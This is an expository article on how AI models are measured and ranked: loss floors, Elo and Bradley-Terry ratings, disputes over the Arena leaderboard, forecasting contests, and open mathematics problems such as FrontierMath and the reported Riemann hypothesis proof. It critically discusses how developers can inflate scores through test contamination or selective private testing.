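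Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the entropy of OpenAI's code. Researchers can fit a curve to the losses of larger and larger models and estimate the floor where it will level off, but the estimate depends on the shape they assume for the curve. Without knowing the floor, they cannot tell how much of a loss of 0.76 is avoidable. The table compares two improvements under three guesses about the floor.

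| Assumed floor | Avoidable loss removed from 0.99 to 0.91 | Avoidable loss removed from 0.80 to 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 12% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 20% |

If the floor is 0.6, the second improvement removes about the same share of the avoidable loss as the first, although the drop is half the size. Equal shares need not mean equal gains in capability. Pachocki expects loss to appear to improve more slowly near the floor, while smaller and smaller drops correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

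If he is right, loss will become harder to use for ranking the strongest models, because the differences that matter would shrink while chance error and the effects of tokenisers and test texts would not. A benchmark near its ceiling has the same problem, but its developers can often find the faulty questions and work out the highest meaningful score.

### Lowering the loss without improving the model

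IT之家 reports that Kaplan also warns that companies could game the measure once it became a target. The simplest way is to include some of the test text in the training data. If a model with a loss of 0.80 memorised 5% of the tokens perfectly and predicted the rest as before, its loss would fall to 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's model began to produce major mathematical results. Test text can also get into the training data by accident, since code is often copied from one project to another.

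Training on a lot of text in the same style as the test is harder to detect. The model really would predict such text better, so its loss would fall, but it might not improve at anything else. Keeping the test text secret makes this kind of training more difficult, though someone outside the company then has to choose the text and run the test.

Developers also decide where pretraining ends, and Pachocki admits that new methods can blur the line between the stages. A company could spend less on pretraining and more on reinforcement learning, which would make its models look weaker by their loss than they are. According to Faisal, Kaplan wants to replace a single limit on loss with several measures, including a capability index such as the ECI, measured after all training is complete. The index would include the effects of reinforcement learning but would again depend on benchmarks hard enough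 for the best models. He also proposes placing outside auditors inside the companies to check figures for models that the public cannot use.

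## Contests and unsolved problems as tests

A capability index needs benchmarks hard enough for the best models, and somebody has to write those benchmarks and their answers. Evaluators can avoid this work by having systems compete with each other, so that the test gets harder whenever a rival improves, or by setting tasks whose answers nobody has published or even knows.

### How a contest becomes a rating

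The *Elo system*, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player a number. When player A meets player B, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If A has a rating of 1600 and B has 1200, the exponent is −1 and E is 1/1.1, or 0.91. Leaving draws aside, a 400-point lead therefore means odds of 10 to 1. A 200-point lead means about 3 to 1.

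After each game, A's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K is a constant. If K is 32 and E is about 0.91, A gains 3 points for beating B and drops 29 for losing.

The *Bradley-Terry model*, from 1952, uses the same curve but fits all the results at once. Each player has a strength, π, and

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

If A has a strength of 10 and its opponent has a strength of 1, A wins 10 games in 11, as before. An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of a player's strength, plus a constant. Elo updates ratings after each game, so they depend on the order in which results arrive. The Bradley-Terry model suits AI models better because most of them don't change between games. It is also the Rasch model with an opponent in place of a question.

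A rating describes a player's chances against a particular pool of opponents. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is on the ECI, so a rating of 1500 on one leaderboard can't be compared with 1500 on another. Equal rating gaps mean equal odds of winning, but not necessarily equal differences in capability.

The best chess engines play almost perfectly and draw nearly all their games against each other from the normal starting position. If one engine wins 2 games and draws 98, it scores 51%, which converts to a lead of only 7 Elo points, and two wins to none could easily be luck. Draws, like benchmark questions that both models get right, don't help show which is better. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, even a perfect engine could never lead a nearly perfect one by much. Organisers of engine tournaments get more decisive games by starting from lopsided positions and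 letting each engine play both sides. The size of the lead then depends partly on the positions they choose.

Both formulas also assume that results are *transitive*, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A will tend to beat C. Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. In a pool of three, all get the same rating. Then two more players identical to B join, and everyone plays everyone else equally often.

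| Player | Average score among three | Average score among five |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% |
| B | 50% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 40% |

A now ranks first and C last, though neither has changed. A developer could shift its rivals' ratings this way by entering several similar models in a contest.

### Letting users vote

The best-known contest between language models began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Visitors can ask for work that no program can grade, such as a tactful letter. They may also prefer a confident answer to a correct one, especially if they can't check which is correct.

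ITHome's weekly ranking of AI models, *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), gives Arena's text ratings for 23 to 29 November. These are some of the top ten.

| Rank | Model | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 28,856 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 18,959 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 3 | 84,109 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1502 ± 8 | 5,842 |
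| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,030 |

First place and tenth are 26 points apart, so visitors would prefer the leader to the tenth model about 54% of the time. Carbon's 7-point lead over Argon implies a 51% win rate. To confirm an edge that small at the usual 5% significance level, Arena would need about 9,500 votes directly comparing those two models, not counting ties.

Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, is level in Arena's vote with Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Perhaps both models answer everyday requests well enough that voters choose between them by taste. Fable 5.2 leads Arena's separate leaderboard for building web pages, where it is 77 points ahead of the tenth-placed model, equivalent to a 61% win rate against it. Harder requests probably reveal more of the differences between models.

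Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena's own policies had distorted its rankings. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The team examined about two million votes and found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

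On any leaderboard, the best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect but reported the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Their experiments on the live site are better evidence. They entered the same small model twice, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

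In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena points out that the simulation's results depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. It puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain disappears as new votes come in. It also notes that the error ranges of the two identical copies overlap.

LMArena's estimate is plausible. At current error rates, a rating from 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical versions would on average be rated 13 or 14 points too high. But the top models are now so close that 11 points would lift the tenth one into a tie for third. New votes correct only the part of a rating that came from luck. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so visitors probably preferred one of them. LMArena thinks it is good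 if testing helps a company find its best model, but a company with 27 tries can choose the version that best suits Arena's visitors, an option that a rival with one try lacks.

Access to the site's data was uneven too. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training data from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a language model, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters.

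The site has since changed some of its rules, but Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows companies to test several private versions and to withdraw them. Singh and colleagues wanted to limit such testing. If a company tested a model before release, Arena now marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also publishes a list of retired models. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a new weighting that stops frequently shown models from counting too heavily, but widens the error ranges and produces more ties. Arena prints the best and worst rank each model could plausibly have.

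### Questions about the future

Competitors in a forecasting contest respond before the correct answers exist. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, argues that its questions therefore can't leak into a model's training data, and that they won't saturate because the organisers can keep making them harder.

In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus had 173 AI forecasting programs, or bots, give probabilities for 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of these questions, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus formed a team of the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so luck on the 99 didn't affect the selection. It then combined the forecasts of the bot team, and separately those of the professionals, usually by taking the median.

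The score compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, if the professionals gave the actual outcome 66% and the bots gave it 60%, the professionals would gain 100 × ln(0.66/0.60), or 9.5 points. In spring, the professionals led by 1.25 points per question, with a 95% range from 4.87 ahead to 2.37 behind. That is roughly the lead they would get by giving the actual outcome 60.8% when the bots gave it 60%. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points.

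*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead over the bots shrank again over the summer, to 0.26 points. The change from spring was well within what chance could produce. Four of the ten professionals each beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

The spring results imply a standard deviation of about 18 points per question, so a true gap of 1.25 points would reach 1.96 standard errors at about 810 questions. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 1,660. At around 100 shared questions per season and three seasons a year, even 810 would take nearly three years, and the bots would have changed long before then. Metaculus would need over 500 times as many questions as it had for the summer gap to become significant.

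The bots are also hard to rank among themselves. When Metaculus gave 65 bots the same instructions but different models, GPT-5.1 came first with an average of 11.3 points, but its range of 7.2 to 15.5 overlapped with the twelfth bot's range of 1.8 to 10.0. None of these standard bots reached the top ten in the main contest. The winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several news and search tools before it forecasts, so its place is evidence about the whole system rather than the model alone.

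Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, in September 2026. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose writer works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such wins to exhibition results and does not treat them as proof of equality. The winner among hundreds of entrants is also likely to have had some luck.

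Competitors may be able to copy other people's forecasts even when they can't copy the answers. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the top systems may be repackaging prediction-market prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. If two systems both copy the market, the contest can't show which is the better forecaster.

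Metaculus's claim that harder questions prevent saturation is also doubtful. Some events are close to random, so even perfect forecasts have some unavoidable error, as text prediction does, and two perfect forecasters would tie on every question. Harder questions help only if the extra difficulty lies in finding and using evidence, which a better forecaster can do.

### Research problems with no published solution

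Mathematics has less of this randomness, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who finds it. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research and kept their answers unpublished and encrypted while others tried to solve them. According to the Harvard Department of Mathematics, AI systems collectively solved at least six within a week. However, some solutions were almost impossible to check, and it was often unclear how much mathematicians had helped.

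The second batch of First Proof problems had stricter rules. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) describes how the organisers themselves tested several AI systems on ten new problems. Mathematicians marked the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026) lists four possible grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and rejection. The best system got six or seven problems basically right, a result Scientific American reported under the headline *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. According to Harvard FAS, Abouzaid told a webinar that checking the solutions had been very hard.

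A test with ten problems can detect only a large difference between two systems. Under the six-disagreement rule for paired comparisons, showing that one system is better would require it to solve six problems that the other missed and miss none that the other solved. A system that solves seven problems may therefore be no better than one that solves four.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI groups them by mathematical importance and writes a program, called a verifier, to check proposed solutions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) gives the rules at the full launch in July. A model gets four runs at each problem, each with up to a million tokens of output, and can use Python, a command line and web search. A mathematician confirms any solution that the verifier accepts.

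The first success came in March 2026, on a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian and Larson had tried to solve it several times. The first solution showed that AI could solve the conjecture, but it wasn't much evidence that one model was ahead, because three other models reportedly solved it afterwards.

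Epoch AI had classed each problem as solved either by AI alone or by people, but by September some solutions fitted neither category. Mathematicians had solved several problems by steering a model through many rounds, and probably could not have solved them without it. Epoch AI added a third label, "human + AI". It also discloses that OpenAI is the only organisation to have bought access to the verifiers. Anyone with that access can check as many attempts as they can afford, which would be an unfair advantage in a ranking.

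A newer benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), comes closest to a controlled contest on open problems. It uses 68 unsolved problems chosen from a list of 652 associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Five AI systems had to prove or disprove the conjectures without human help, on a budget of $300 per problem. The proofs had to be in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). Even if the other four systems had solved none, a lead of two would be too small to establish that Astra was better.

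### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows

In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof within a day. No earlier proof existed, so Claude could not have recalled one.

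The proof shows that Claude, working with an expert, can do mathematics of this difficulty, which no score on an easier test could have shown as clearly. It is less certain what Claude could have done alone. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says that it far outpaced him near the end. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that they worked together for about six weeks.

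Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis a few months earlier and had instead found a new related result, Anthropic reported in August. TechSpot adds that the attempt involved 60 copies of Claude and 650 failed ideas, and that the human input was mostly encouragement. Expert direction may explain why the later attempt succeeded, but so may a stronger model, more computing power, or luck in which ideas came up. Nobody varied one of these while holding the others fixed.

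The proof is even weaker evidence of how Claude compares with other companies' models. To infer that Claude was ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, a reader would need to know how those models do on the same problem with six weeks of help from a comparable mathematician, and they may never have been tested that way. Companies also announce successes more readily than failures, so the public record doesn't show how many famous problems each model has attempted.

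Ranking models by which one solves a problem first can be misleading. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's then-unreleased Astra model solved ten major open problems, including whether "nonsofic" groups, a kind of algebraic structure, exist. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* includes a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable then proved the same result in ordinary chat windows. These models had help that Astra lacked, because their users knew that an AI could solve the problem and which answer to expect. Even so, it would have been wrong to conclude from Astra's success that the older models could not prove the result.

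### Ranking models on problems that work only once

An open problem can help rank models only if they all attempt it before a solution is public, because of contamination. Even then, a single problem carries little information. Suppose model A would solve 30% of open problems of a certain kind and model B 20%, and their successes are independent. On any one problem, A alone succeeds 24% of the time and B alone 14%. When only one model succeeds, it is A, the better model, 63% of the time. An evaluator would need about 140 problems, twice as many as *FrontierMath Erdős* has, for the ten-point gap to reach 1.96 standard errors.

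Someone has to choose the problems before any results are known, because a company that chooses them afterwards can pick the ones its model solved. All the models should start at the same time, with the same tools and either no human help or the same written hints. The evaluator should publish every attempt, including the failures, and keep the verifiers separate from the companies.

Equal budgets are hard to define when models have different prices per token. At the prices ITHome lists, a $300 limit allows Claude Opus 5.5 to produce 15 million tokens of output but Claude Fable 5.2 only 7.5 million. Setting the limit in tokens removes that advantage but doesn't account for the price difference, which matters to anyone paying for the model. The evaluator has to decide which comparison is wanted, or test at several budgets and see whether the order changes.

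A fixed budget also makes it harder to find the most a model can do. A model that scores zero with $300 and no help might succeed with six weeks of help from a skilled mathematician. An evaluator who wants a ranking should hold conditions equal, even if every model then does worse than it could. An evaluator who wants to know whether an ability exists at all would do better to give each model the best help available, though the results won't be comparable.

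Evaluators can test new models on the problems that remain unsolved, but these are likely to be harder than the original set, so a later model's success rate on them isn't comparable with an earlier model's. An evaluator could link the rounds of testing by also giving new problems to a few older models, which is how the Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks. The link would be weak if the older models solved almost none of the new problems, and companies would have to keep those models available.
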